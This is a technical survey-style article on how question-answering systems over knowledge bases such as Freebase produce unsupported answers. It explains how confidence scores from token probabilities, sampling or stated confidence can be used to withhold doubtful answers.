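# Invented answers in question answering over knowledge bases, and withholding answers by model confidence

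## How questions are answered from a knowledge base, and what counts as an invented answer

Knowledge base question answering uses a store of structured facts to answer questions asked in ordinary language. Public stores such as Freebase, Wikidata and DBpedia hold millions or billions of facts, but querying them directly requires a formal language that few people can write. A language model can translate questions into that language, but it can also return an answer that the store does not support, worded as fluently as a correct one. One remedy is to measure the model's confidence in each answer and withhold answers for which confidence is low.

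### Entities, relations and triples

A knowledge base, also called a knowledge graph, stores each fact as a triple of an entity, a named relation and a second entity. Entities are things such as people and books. Each entity has one or more types, such as Person or Book, and each relation connects entities of particular types. The types and relations make up the base's schema, and the entities and triples make up its data. The small base below extends an example from *Iterative Repair with Weak Verifiers for Few-shot Transfer in KBQA with Unanswerability* (Sawhney, Yadav and colleagues, 2024).

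| Entity | Relation | Entity |
|---|---|---|
| Quentin Blake | writer | *Snuff* |
| Quentin Blake | designer | *The BFG* |
| Quentin Blake | illustrator | *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* |
| Roald Dahl | writer | *The BFG* |
| Roald Dahl | writer | *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* |

The first row means that Quentin Blake wrote *Snuff*. The question "Which book was illustrated by Quentin Blake?" needs only the third triple. Asking who wrote the book that Blake illustrated takes a chain of two triples, which makes it a multi-hop question.

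Real knowledge bases are less tidy. Freebase gives every entity a code and every relation a long name, such as people.marriage.spouse (Lan, He and colleagues, 2021, *Complex Knowledge Base Question Answering*). A single triple can link two spouses but has no room for the year they married, so Freebase adds an artificial node for the marriage and attaches the spouses and the date to it.

### The first design: write a query and run it

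Nearly every system begins by matching a phrase in the question to an entity in the knowledge base, called the topic entity. Here, the phrase "Quentin Blake" matches the entity Quentin Blake. An error in this step carries through to every later one. Systems differ in how they proceed from there.

In the first approach, a model translates the question into a logical form, a formal query that a database engine runs on the knowledge base. A survey by Lan and colleagues divides this process into four steps: the model encodes the question, produces a query with empty slots, fills the slots with entities and relations that exist in the base, and sends the completed query to the engine. In newer systems, a language model does most of this in a single step. In *Beyond Seen Data* (2025), for instance, a retriever finds the 20 most relevant relations and the two most likely entities for each name in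 the question, and a fine-tuned model writes the query given that list.

SPARQL is the usual query language. For the Blake question the query is

`SELECT ?x WHERE { Quentin_Blake illustrator ?x }`

which matches every x in a triple (Quentin Blake, illustrator, x). Many research systems write s-expressions instead, a more compact notation that works on sets and converts easily to SPARQL:

`(AND Book (JOIN (R illustrator) Quentin_Blake))`

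Here R reverses the relation so it runs from book to illustrator, JOIN collects everything the reversed relation links to Blake, and AND keeps only the books. Both queries return *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*.

If the query uses "writer" instead of "illustrator", the engine returns *Snuff*, a real book with a real link to Blake, and nothing in the output shows that it answers a different question. Yih, Richardson and colleagues (2016), in *The Value of Semantic Parse Labeling for Knowledge Base Question Answering*, report a parser that made this kind of mistake. Given a question about the songs Justin Bieber wrote, it chose the relation for an artist's tracks instead of the one for a composer's compositions. A query can also go wrong in its filters. To find who voiced Meg on *Family Guy*, a query has to go from the character through her television appearances to an actor, and keep only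 voice performances in that series. Without that filter, it may also return people with some other kind of credit for the part.

A model is most likely to substitute a wrong relation when the right one is missing from the knowledge base. In *Do I have the Knowledge to Answer?*, Patidar, Faldu and colleagues (2022) deleted from Freebase the relation between football leagues and the league system they belong to. They then asked which leagues share a system with the Highland Football League, a question that had seven answers before the deletion. The model instead used the relation between a league and its sport and returned 152 leagues, including one of the original seven.

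Another of their models, RnG-KBQA, filled a gap with a relation name that does not exist in Freebase. Such a query finds nothing, and when a query fails, RnG-KBQA falls back on its top-ranked candidate or on the query of a similar training question. This fallback rests on the assumption that an answer must exist. Sawhney and colleagues found the same assumption in an earlier system, FuSIC-KBQA, which rewrites its query until the engine returns something. If the base does not contain the answer, this rewriting can succeed only by producing a wrong query.

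### The second design: retrieve a subgraph and read it

In the second design, which uses no query, a retriever extracts the part of the base that seems relevant to the question, called the retrieved subgraph, and a model selects or writes the answer from it. According to Lan and colleagues, older versions used a neural network to score the entities in the subgraph and often returned all those above a preset score. In newer versions, a general-purpose language model receives the triples as text.

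Li, Miao and Li (2024), in *Simple Is Effective*, describe SubgraphRAG, a system of the newer kind. A text encoder turns every entity and relation into a vector in advance, and each question into a vector when it arrives. A small network then estimates the probability that each triple near the topic entity is relevant. Its inputs are the question's vector, the vectors of the triple's three parts, and numbers that encode the distance and direction of the triple's two entities from the topic entity. The system lists the K triples with the highest probabilities in a prompt, with a worked example that shows the language model how to reason from the triples before answering. The choice of K is a compromise, because a small K may leave out the triple that matters and a large K surrounds it with irrelevant ones.

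Even if the retriever returns all five triples of the small base, the model may answer *Matilda*, drawing on its training text, because Blake did illustrate that book. It may also answer *The BFG*, either from memory, since Blake illustrated that too, or because it treated "designer" as "illustrator". The answer alone doesn't show which. *KG-Guard* (Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz, 2026) describes both causes, reliance on memory and faulty reasoning over the relations. In its main experiments, the model may return only entities present in the subgraph or the word "unknown". This restriction rules out *Matilda* but still allows *The BFG*, which is in the subgraph.

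Researchers have not settled which of the two routes matters more. *Mindful-RAG* (2024) sorted the failures of one such system on a standard test set and attributed most of them to the language model's reasoning and the rest to structural problems with the graph. *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* (2025) puts more weight on memory, arguing that a model relies on what it learned in training when it forms only a weak internal representation of the listed triples. Sometimes the retriever, rather than the reader, causes the failure by leaving out the triple that contains the answer.

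### Three test sets

Most of the experiments in this field use questions over Freebase, whose last version dates from August 2015.

WebQuestionsSP (WebQSP), by Yih and colleagues, has 4,737 questions that people typed into Google, each with a SPARQL query written by an expert. Of these, 1,639 are in the test set. Most of the 4,737 questions are short and need one or two relations.

ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ) has 34,689 harder questions. Talmor and Berant (2018) built it in *The Web as a Knowledge-base for Answering Complex Questions* by automatically extending WebQSP queries with extra hops, conditions, comparisons and superlatives. They ran the extended queries on Freebase to get the answers, and paid crowd workers to rewrite the machine-made questions in natural English.

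*Beyond I.I.D* (Gu, Sadler and colleagues, 2020) introduces GrailQA, a dataset of 64,331 questions from 86 subject domains. Each question involves up to four relations and has a logical form written as an s-expression. Some test questions combine relations from the training data in new ways, and others use relations or types absent from that data.

### What counts as an invented answer

An invented answer is one that a system states as fact but the knowledge base does not support. The wider literature calls this hallucination. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, separate output that contradicts its source from output that the source can neither confirm nor refute. They also distinguish faithfulness, which is agreement with the source, from factuality, which is agreement with the world. *Matilda* is factual but unfaithful, so it counts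 as invented even though it is true. Someone who queries a hospital's or a company's own knowledge base usually wants an answer traceable to that base, and can't tell whether a remembered answer is true without checking it elsewhere.

*Snuff* also counts as invented, although the book exists and is in the base, because the base contains no triple to support the answer that Blake illustrated it.

An outdated answer is wrong but not invented if the system found it in the knowledge base. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a WebQSP question about the current president of Peru whose listed answer is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016. A system could return his name because the base still lists him as president. Updating the base would correct this error. Withholding doubtful answers will not help much, since the system is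 likely to be confident in an answer it found in the base.

Researchers rarely apply the definition directly in experiments. They compare each answer with a gold list, which contains the answers marked correct in the test set, and treat any answer not on the list as invented. Sawczyn and colleagues label returned entities this way. This method can label a correct answer as invented when the gold list is incomplete or has the answer under another name. For a WebQSP question asking what the Australian dollar is called, the gold answer is "AUD", so a program that compares strings will reject "Australian dollar".

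It is hard to say how often the gold lists mislead. Zhang and colleagues checked samples by hand and judged only 52% of WebQSP examples, 49% of CWQ examples and 30% of GrailQA examples to be correct. The datasets' creators had reported far better figures. Yih and colleagues found 94% of labels correct in a sample of 50, and Gu and colleagues found that 3 questions in 100 did not match their query. Part of the gap arises because Zhang and colleagues counted outdated answers as errors, even though an outdated gold answer still agrees with an old knowledge base. They also checked only 60 GrailQA questions, which leaves a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. Some of the answers marked as invented in a WebQSP experiment are therefore false alarms, but not necessarily half, and nobody has measured the proportion. Comparing two systems marked against the same list is safer than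 relying on either system's absolute rate.

### Questions the base cannot answer

Patidar and colleagues define a question as answerable for a given knowledge base if it has a valid logical form, meaning one that runs without error, and that logical form returns at least one answer. Later work has adopted this definition. If a question is unanswerable, every entity a system returns for it is invented.

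| What is missing | In the small base | The right query | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A type | no type Book | does not exist | NK ("no knowledge") |
| A relation | no relation "illustrator" | does not exist | NK |
| An entity named in the question | no Quentin Blake | does not exist | NK |
| A fact | "illustrator" exists, but Blake's triple is gone | runs and returns nothing | NA ("no answer") |

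A missing entity that the question does not name, such as the book itself, belongs in the last row because the query is still valid without it. Sawhney and colleagues put all missing entities in that row. A question with several answers stays answerable until all of them are missing from the knowledge base. If only some are missing, a faithful system returns the rest.

The difference between the rows matters when building a system of the first design. If the relation is missing, every query that runs is wrong; "writer" returns *Snuff* and "designer" returns *The BFG*. If only the fact is missing, the right query is still available, but the system has to accept an empty result as correct when it could easily mistake it for an error. *RetinaQA* (2024), a model built for this task, must likewise produce either NK or a valid query with NA.

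In the second design, the language model receives only the retrieved subgraph, so a question that is answerable from the base may be unanswerable from the subgraph. *MissDiag* (2026) warns that a drop in score on an incomplete base can combine the effects of the missing evidence, the system's response to it and the scoring method.

Some unanswerable questions don't fit the table. They may rest on a false premise, such as a question about which European university employs someone who works in America, or they may be vague or outside the scope of the knowledge base. Yih and colleagues set aside 1,073 of their 5,810 source questions, including "where did romans go?", because the annotators could not write a complete query for them. WebQSP, CWQ and GrailQA were meant to contain only answerable questions, so a refusal never counts as correct on these sets, and a system loses no score by always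 guessing. Patidar and colleagues therefore built GrailQAbility, a version of GrailQA that includes unanswerable questions, by deleting parts of Freebase.

### Confidence, threshold and abstention

A confidence score is a number meant to rise with the chance that an answer is correct. The developer picks a threshold, and the system abstains when an answer scores below it, returning "unknown" or something similar instead. Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 30 wrong, and a threshold then withholds 25 of its answers, 18 wrong and 7 right. The answer rate, the share of questions answered, falls to 75%. The error rate among answered questions falls from 30% to 16% (12 of 75), but the user never sees the seven correct answers that were withheld. Abstention differs from an empty query result (NA), which means that the knowledge base holds no such fact. A system can return NA with full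 confidence.

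## How often models invent answers despite having a knowledge base, and why

A language model can invent a large share of its answers even when its prompt includes a subgraph and allows it to answer "unknown". Sawczyn and colleagues measured this share while gathering data to train a detector of wrong answers. They gave Llama-4-Scout, a Meta model with 109 billion parameters, each question with a retrieved subgraph, and allowed it to return only entities from the subgraph or the word "unknown". They applied no confidence threshold. The questions came from WebQSP, CWQ and PUGG, a Polish dataset over Wikidata.

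### Measured rates

| Test split | Wrong | Correct | "Unknown" | Error among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 46.2% | 47.9% | 5.8% | 49.1% |
| CWQ | 55.1% | 21.7% | 23.1% | 71.7% |
| PUGG | 62.9% | 24.9% | 12.2% | 71.6% |

The first three columns are shares of all outputs, counting each returned entity and each "unknown" as one output. Since the model often returns several entities for one WebQSP question, these shares understate how often it abstained. It abstained on 16.8% of questions in WebQSP, 37.8% in CWQ and 21.2% in PUGG.

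Because the labelling rule checks entities only against the gold list, the gaps that Zhang and colleagues found in the WebQSP and CWQ lists raise the error rate. The table does not count gold answers that the model left out, although a WebQSP test question has 10.2 gold answers on average and the model returned only about three answers.

Changing the retriever made little difference. When the model received the 100 triples most similar to the question instead of a compact connected subgraph, about 52% of the answers it gave were wrong on WebQSP, 75% on CWQ and 74% on PUGG. These shares are calculated from the score of a baseline that marks every answer as wrong. The choice of model had a larger effect. By the same calculation, GPT OSS 20B, a much smaller model, was wrong in about 55% of the answers it gave on CWQ and 62% on PUGG, though it may have reached those rates partly by abstaining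 more often.

### With and without the answer in the subgraph

Sawczyn and colleagues also split the results by whether the subgraph contained at least one gold answer.

| Test split | Questions with a gold answer in the subgraph | Abstention without a gold answer | Abstention with one | Wrong among answers given, with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 63.0% | 39.1% | 3.6% | 38.7% |
| CWQ | 39.9% | 55.4% | 11.2% | 42.4% |
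| PUGG | 47.7% | 39.6% | 1.0% | 42.5% |

The training and validation splits gave similar results. Across all splits, the model abstained on 35 to 57% of the questions whose subgraph contained no gold answer. When the subgraph did contain one, 38 to 47% of the answers the model gave were wrong.

The model was usually right to abstain when it did. Depending on the test set, 86% to 98% of its abstentions were on questions for which the retriever had found no gold answer. But it abstained too rarely. On 22% of all WebQSP questions, 27% of CWQ questions and 32% of PUGG questions, it named an entity even though the subgraph contained no gold answer. All of these answers are wrong by definition, since the model could choose only from the subgraph.

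The last column is harder to interpret, because a subgraph can contain the right entity without the triple that makes it the answer. In the previous section's small knowledge base, for example, if the triple about the illustrator of *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* were removed, the book would still appear in Roald Dahl's triple. Some of these errors therefore come from missing evidence rather than misreading.

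### Facts that never reach the model

Studies disagree about how many of these errors come from retrieval. In XoG, the system presented in *Explore-over-Graph* (El Khatib and Difallah, 2026), a language model explores the graph step by step from the topic entity, picking relations and then the entities they lead to, until it judges that it can answer. Even with the complete graph, the correct answer was absent from the retrieved chains in 84% of XoG's errors on WebQSP and 86% on CWQ. *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found about seven retrieval failures for every three reasoning failures, averaged over several systems and graphs. *Mindful-RAG*, by contrast, attributed most failures on WebQSP to reasoning.

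The disagreement is smaller than it looks. In XoG the language model itself discards relations during the search, and an answer lost that way counts as a retrieval failure. When El Khatib and Difallah tested this step alone, using the topic entity's own relations in the complete WebQSP graph, the model kept the correct relation for only 80.2% of questions. So part of what they call a retrieval gap comes from the model discarding correct relations. The results also depend on the test set. If the last column of the table above counts answers rather than questions, about a third of Llama-4-Scout's wrong answers on WebQSP were to questions with no gold answer in the subgraph, compared with about seven in ten on CWQ and PUGG. Most of the wrong answers on WebQSP, which is the easier set and the one *Mindful-RAG* used, would then be reading errors.

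Sometimes the knowledge base lacks the needed fact, so the retriever is not at fault. Researchers study this case by deleting triples. *MissDiag* removed 30% of the triples from the evidence for 1,050 questions and compared 13 systems before and after. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of returned answers that are correct with the share of gold answers returned. Deleting the triples nearest the answer lowered every system's F1 by between 10.3 and 21.3 points, while deleting the same proportion at random lowered it by between 1.9 and 12.1. Language models that read the triples directly lost 30.2 points on questions with several answers and 14.4 on questions with one. However, a drop in F1 does not show whether a system invented an answer or gave none, and most deletion experiments have the same limitation.

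Zhou and colleagues built a test set, BRINK, of questions about facts that are missing from a knowledge graph but can be inferred from the facts that remain. A program searches the graph for rules, such as "if X has parent Z and Z has child Y, then X has sibling Y". The researchers then delete a triple that a rule predicts, keep the triples the rule needs, and have GPT-4 write a question about the deleted one. Six systems, all using older language models, found the answers far less often when the triple was deleted than when it was present. On the Wikidata part of BRINK, with entity names visible, the F1 score of one system, StructGPT, fell from 0.81 to 0.40. The scores of two systems trained on such questions fell less, from 0.78 to 0.62 and from 0.79 to 0.68.

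A system can score low on BRINK for being reasonably cautious, because BRINK gives no credit for abstaining. Its rule search accepts rules that hold in as few as 30% of the cases where they apply. One such rule infers the currency of a film's budget from the currency used for the economic output of a place in the film's country. For *Annie Hall*, this is a sensible guess, but it doesn't follow from the graph, so a cautious system might abstain.

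### Memory in place of the graph

When the graph has a gap, the model can fill it from what it learned in training. El Khatib and Difallah's results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the newest models in these deletion tests, suggest that this happens often. They removed 40% of the triples on the paths from topic entities to gold answers, along with any other relation between the same two entities. They ran each model without a graph, with XoG, and with Think-on-Graph (ToG), an older method that follows only stored triples. Each score is the percentage of questions for which the model's answer was on the gold list.

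| Model and method | WebQSP: no graph | Full graph | 40% missing | CWQ: no graph | Full graph | 40% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, ToG | 79.1 | 86.2 | 78.6 | 74.0 | 78.0 | 74.1 |
| GPT-5.5, XoG | 79.1 | 87.3 | 83.8 | 74.0 | 80.5 | 75.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, ToG | 80.7 | 85.8 | 78.6 | 62.8 | 72.6 | 68.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, XoG | 80.7 | 89.2 | 85.4 | 62.8 | 77.6 | 68.8 |

With ToG and the incomplete graph, GPT-5.5 did no better than with no graph, and Claude Opus 4.8 did slightly worse on WebQSP. El Khatib and Difallah argue that memory does not explain XoG's results, because scores are much lower without a graph. That argument is fair for Claude Opus 4.8 on WebQSP, but for GPT-5.5 on CWQ the incomplete graph adds only 1.9 points, so most of its correct answers there could have come from memory.

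These scores are too high for a system that must answer from its own base, because a remembered answer on the gold list counts as correct even though the damaged graph no longer supports it. Where a triple seems to be missing, XoG uses patterns in the rest of the graph to predict which entity probably belongs there. This accounts for much of its advantage over ToG, but a predicted link is not a stored fact, and a user who wants traceable answers would have to be told which links were predictions.

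Zhou and colleagues tested for memory more directly by showing the systems entities' ordinary names, Freebase's official codes, or random numbers. Names raised F1 considerably, while official codes were hardly better than random numbers. The researchers conclude that the models rely on memorised facts. But the experiment does not separate this effect from another way names could help, which is by showing what kind of thing an entity is. For example, a model that can read "Marriage" can rule it out as anyone's spouse because it is not a person.

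Generate-on-Graph deliberately asks the language model to supply missing triples. On the Freebase part of BRINK, with names hidden, it found at least one correct answer for 46% of questions when the graph was complete and for 20% when it was not. A method that looks robust on well-known entities may therefore fail on a private knowledge base, where the model has no memorized facts to draw on.

*Can Knowledge Graphs Make Large Language Models More Trustworthy?* (Sui, He and colleagues, 2025) tests long answers using OKGQA, a set of open-ended questions over DBpedia, such as why Nixon chose to resign in 1974. The researchers split each paragraph-long answer into single claims and checked them against Wikipedia or Google Search. Supplying facts from the graph generally reduced the share of unsupported claims, whereas step-by-step reasoning without the graph could introduce new errors. The graph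 still helped when they corrupted it by swapping relations, redirecting triples to the wrong entity or deleting triples.

Whether that last result is desirable depends on the knowledge base. Because OKGQA checks answers against outside sources, a model scores well if it ignores a corrupted triple and answers from what it learned in training. This is desirable for a public encyclopedia. With a hospital's knowledge base, however, the model would be replacing the hospital's records with what it learned in training, and OKGQA's measures would not detect the substitution.

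### Reading several triples at once

Language models can follow a short chain of triples when nothing else is in the prompt. To check BRINK, Zhou and colleagues gave models the exact triples needed for each question and the rule that connects them. GPT-3.5-turbo returned the deleted answer for 84 to 88% of questions and GPT-4o for 90 to 94%, depending on the graph.

In practice, a system retrieves the useful chain of triples along with many others. Asked who Ian Holm's spouse was, one system answered "Marriage" even though it had retrieved the triple linking Holm to Penelope Wilton. It had also retrieved paths that ran through other actors nominated for the same awards and ended in types of union.

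Irrelevant triples affect some systems much more than others. When *MissDiag* deleted triples around the topic entity that did not involve the answer, the F1 of NSM, an older neural network trained for the task, rose by 24.1 points. The results of the four language models that read the triples directly changed little, ranging from a gain of 0.5 points to a loss of 3.0. For these models, irrelevant triples near the topic entity seem to be a minor problem on these questions.

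CWQ questions need longer chains of links than WebQSP questions, and results on the two datasets differ more in retrieval than in reading. Retrieval found a gold answer for 39.9% of CWQ questions and 63.0% of WebQSP questions. When the subgraph contained a gold answer, Llama-4-Scout's error was 42.4% on CWQ and 38.7% on WebQSP.

### Why the model guesses instead of abstaining

None of these causes explains why a model without evidence names an entity when it could answer "unknown". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to both pretraining and grading.

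In pretraining, a model learns to imitate the distribution of a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare this with an easier task, telling valid statements from errors. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. A test presents valid statements from the training text half the time and random members of E the other half. Any language model can serve as the classifier: it accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. They prove that

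`generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − δ`

where generation error is the probability that the model produces a member of E. The term δ compares the total probability that the model gives to the accepted statements with their probability in the training text. It should be small after ordinary pretraining.

The proof considers the classifier's two kinds of mistake. If it accepts an error, the model has given that error a probability above 1/|E|, which adds to the generation error. If it rejects valid statements, the model has given them too little probability. To within δ, the remaining probability goes to rejected statements. The valid ones among these can hold at most |V|/|E| in total, so the rest goes to errors. The factor of 2 appears because valid statements and errors each make up half the test.

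The bound matters most for facts with no pattern, such as birthdays. Each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, and the person's name gives no clue to the right one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if known, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A private knowledge base is likely to contain many facts like this, which makes what a model learned in training a poor substitute for it.

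The tests developers use to refine and compare models after pretraining also encourage guessing. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, and abstaining scores zero, so guessing is never worse. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive, since a wrong guess still scores no lower than abstaining when the search fails. WebQSP, CWQ and GrailQA create the same incentive.

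They propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of answering is then p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure.

This argument establishes the best strategy on such a test, but not how much of the guessing in current models comes from training toward such tests. Some evidence suggests that a model's willingness to abstain can change separately from its knowledge. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of what models know without any graph in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave responses that matched the entity in question 38.8% of the time. Llama's responses were invented 30.0% of the time and Gemma's 58.7%, because Llama abstained far more often. *Rewarding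 Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Models can also abstain too often. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions in *KGHaluBench*.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) attributes invented answers to the models' architecture rather than to grading. It argues that a transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, must always produce some text and has no way to detect when that text lacks grounding. On this view, training a model to say "I don't know" teaches it only when that phrase usually appears, and better benchmarks will prevent some invented answers without removing the cause.

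The objection is weaker against the grading argument than it seems. Kalai and colleagues also argue that errors originate before any grading, and their bound does not depend on the architecture. A learned pattern can still be useful, too. Llama-4-Scout abstained on 39.1% of WebQSP questions when the subgraph lacked a gold answer and on 3.6% when it had one. The questions without a gold answer may be harder, but a gap that large is difficult to explain if the model's abstentions are unrelated to the evidence. The connection is loose, though, since the model still answered 60.9% of the questions whose subgraph lacked a gold answer.

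## Getting a confidence score from the model and testing it

A developer can calculate a confidence score from the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, from how often the model gives the same answer when the question is repeated, or from a confidence rating that the model generates for its own answer. These methods differ in how much computation and what access to the model they require.

| Score | Calculation | Extra cost | Access needed |
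|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | multiply or average the probabilities of the answer's tokens | almost none | token probabilities |
| First-token confidence | measure how widely the model spreads its probability at the first word of the answer | almost none | the 100 highest token probabilities at that position |
| Sample agreement | find the share of repeated answers that match | about ten more answers, sometimes a second model to compare them | text only |
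| True-or-false check | ask whether the answer is true and read the probability of "True" | one short call | token probabilities |
| Stated confidence | ask for a number along with the answer | a few tokens | text only |

### Token probabilities

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. If an answer has n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the model's probability for the whole answer is the product

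`p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ`

Suppose *The BFG* takes three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95. The product is 0.684. Products shrink as answers get longer, so *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* will tend to score lower than *The BFG* even if the model is equally sure of both. The geometric mean corrects for length. *I-CALM* (2026) calculates it from the log probabilities that a model's API returns:

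`exp( (1/n) × Σ log pᵢ )`

For the same three tokens, the exponential of the mean log probability is 0.88. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) uses the mean log probability without the exponential, which ranks answers in the same order.

Averaging can hide a low probability on the one token that matters, especially in a query. Suppose the query for the Blake question has 12 tokens. The model gives eleven of them a probability of 0.99 each, but gives "illustrator" only 0.55 because it also assigns probability to "writer". The product is 0.49, but the geometric mean is 0.94, which barely reflects the uncertainty about the relation.

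Entezari Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei (2025), in *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models*, addressed this problem for SQL, the query language of ordinary databases. Their score ignores tokens that cannot change the result, such as optional keywords, and adds together the probabilities of equivalent forms such as "select" and "SELECT". They tested it with four models on 2,567 questions from two benchmarks. Scores from token probabilities worked better than either agreement between samples or the model's stated confidence, and the version adapted to SQL did best. Averaging the token probabilities was steadier on long queries, while multiplying them worked better on simple queries when the score covered only table names, column names and condition values. A similar filter should suit SPARQL and s-expressions, where most of the uncertainty is in the choice of entity and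 relation.

Some services return no token probabilities. For such cases, Quevedo, Rivas and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Model Generation*, had a second model read the answer and used that model's token probabilities instead. They fed four numbers, including the lowest and the average token probability, to a small classifier. With one second model, the classifier correctly labelled 95% of answers as right or wrong on the question-answering part of HaluEval, a benchmark that pairs a right answer with an invented one. But it reached 96% without seeing the question. It had probably learned how HaluEval's invented answers are worded, which would not help when the answers are entity names from a graph.

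### The first token of the answer

Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, argue that in a short factual answer most of the doubt is already visible at the first token, where the model commits itself to an entity. They skip spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:", take the 100 most probable tokens at that position, and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1. The score is then

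`confidence = 1 − H / log 100, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ`

H is the entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability and log 100 when all 100 tokens are equally likely. The score therefore runs from 0 to 1, but it is not a probability of being right. If the model splits evenly between two tokens, H is log 2 and the score is 0.85, although either of two equally likely answers is right at most half the time.

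Knowledge bases cause two further problems for this score. *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* and *Charlie and the Great Glass Elevator* begin with the same word, so the first token can have a high probability even when the model is unsure which title is right. A system that returns Freebase codes instead of names will often have this problem, since many codes start alike. Questions with several right answers can make the score too low. If the base lists three books that Blake illustrated, a model that has read all three triples correctly may divide its first-token probability among them and look unsure. This matters on WebQSP, which has long lists of gold answers.

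### Agreement among repeated answers

A developer can also put the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how often each entity appears. An entity that appears in 7 of 10 answers scores 0.7. Because each entity in a list gets its own count, questions with several answers cause fewer problems for this score than for the first-token score. The detector SelfCheckGPT also relies on repeated answers.

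Differences in wording can hide agreement between answers. Suppose ten answers about Australia's currency are four "AUD", three "Australian dollar" and three "New Zealand dollar". Matching strings gives the top answer a score of 0.4, but merging the two names for the same currency raises the score to 0.7. The usual way to merge answers is to have a second model judge whether one statement implies another, and to group two answers if each implies the other. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* groups ten extra answers this way, then calculates the entropy over the groups, known as semantic entropy.

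Semantic entropy describes the whole spread of answers, whereas agreement describes one answer. *Double-Calibration* (2026), which deals with knowledge graphs, makes the same distinction between uncertainty and confidence. If ten answers fall into groups of seven, two and one, the question has a semantic entropy of 0.80 whichever answer the system returns. Agreement is 0.7 for the most common answer and 0.1 for the rarest, so it is more useful for deciding whether to withhold a single entity.

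With a knowledge base, the second model is often unnecessary, because two names for one entity share a code. A system that writes queries can run each sampled query and group the queries by their results, as Entezari Maleki and colleagues did with SQL. Empty results need separate treatment, because ten unrelated wrong queries that all return nothing would otherwise count as perfect agreement.

Sampled queries can also improve the answer itself. Ozsoy (2026), in *Extending Confidence-Based Text2Cypher with Grammar and Schema Aware Filtering*, had a model write several queries in Cypher, a language for graph databases, dropped those with low confidence and chose among the rest by vote. On 789 questions, the share of queries that ran successfully rose from 77.6% to 85.4%. The overlap between the returned results and the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose only from 0.20 to 0.24. Some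 of this gain may come from the voting rather than the filter. The low overlap also shows that a query can run successfully without returning the correct results.

Ten extra answers per question can be too expensive. Joo, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, used just one. They asked text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, each question a second time and began its answer with "I am not sure but it could be". On 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts, 88% of the right answers and 45% of the wrong ones stayed the same. Withholding every answer that changed would have removed about 358 of 654 wrong answers and 43 of 346 right ones, cutting the error rate among the remaining answers from 65% to 49%. The model answered from memory. Human annotators decided whether two answers agreed, so an automatic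 version might do worse.

### Asking the model

The simplest score is a number the model writes next to its answer, usually between 0 and 1 or between 0 and 100. This works with any model, including those whose probabilities are unavailable. Models also express doubt in words, such as "I'm not sure, but maybe", and a program has to turn those words into a number or a decision to abstain.

A true-or-false check uses a separate prompt that shows the model the question and its proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true. The score is the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". If "True" has a probability of 0.6 and "False" has 0.2, the score is 0.75. Entezari Maleki and colleagues tested this check, and confidence numbers stated by the model, on SQL queries the model had written. One version also showed the model what its query had returned. Every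 version did worse than the best scores from token probabilities.

### Why restricting the output inflates confidence

When a system restricts the model to entities from the retrieved subgraph, as Sawczyn and colleagues did, a program sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero at each step and rescales the others to add up to 1. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, write the rescaling as

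`restricted probability = original probability / α`

where α is the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens. Since α is never more than 1, an allowed token's probability can rise but not fall.

Suppose a subgraph has only two possible answers, A and B, each one token long, and the model gives A a probability of 0.06, B 0.02 and everything else 0.92. Here α is 0.08, and dividing by it raises A to 0.75 and B to 0.25. If A is *The BFG*, the model now appears fairly sure of it, although most of the original probability may have been on *Matilda*, which is not in the subgraph. The 0.75 is a sensible estimate only of how likely A is if the answer must be A or B. Allowing "unknown" helps only as far as the model gives it some probability. If 0.02 of the 0.92 belonged to "unknown", A would still score 0.6.

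Long names inflate the geometric mean further. Once the first token rules out all but one entity in the subgraph, every later token has a probability of 1. A six-token name whose first token has a probability of 0.75 therefore has a geometric mean of 0.95. Repeated sampling under the same restriction does not avoid the inflation, since A would appear in seven or eight of every ten samples.

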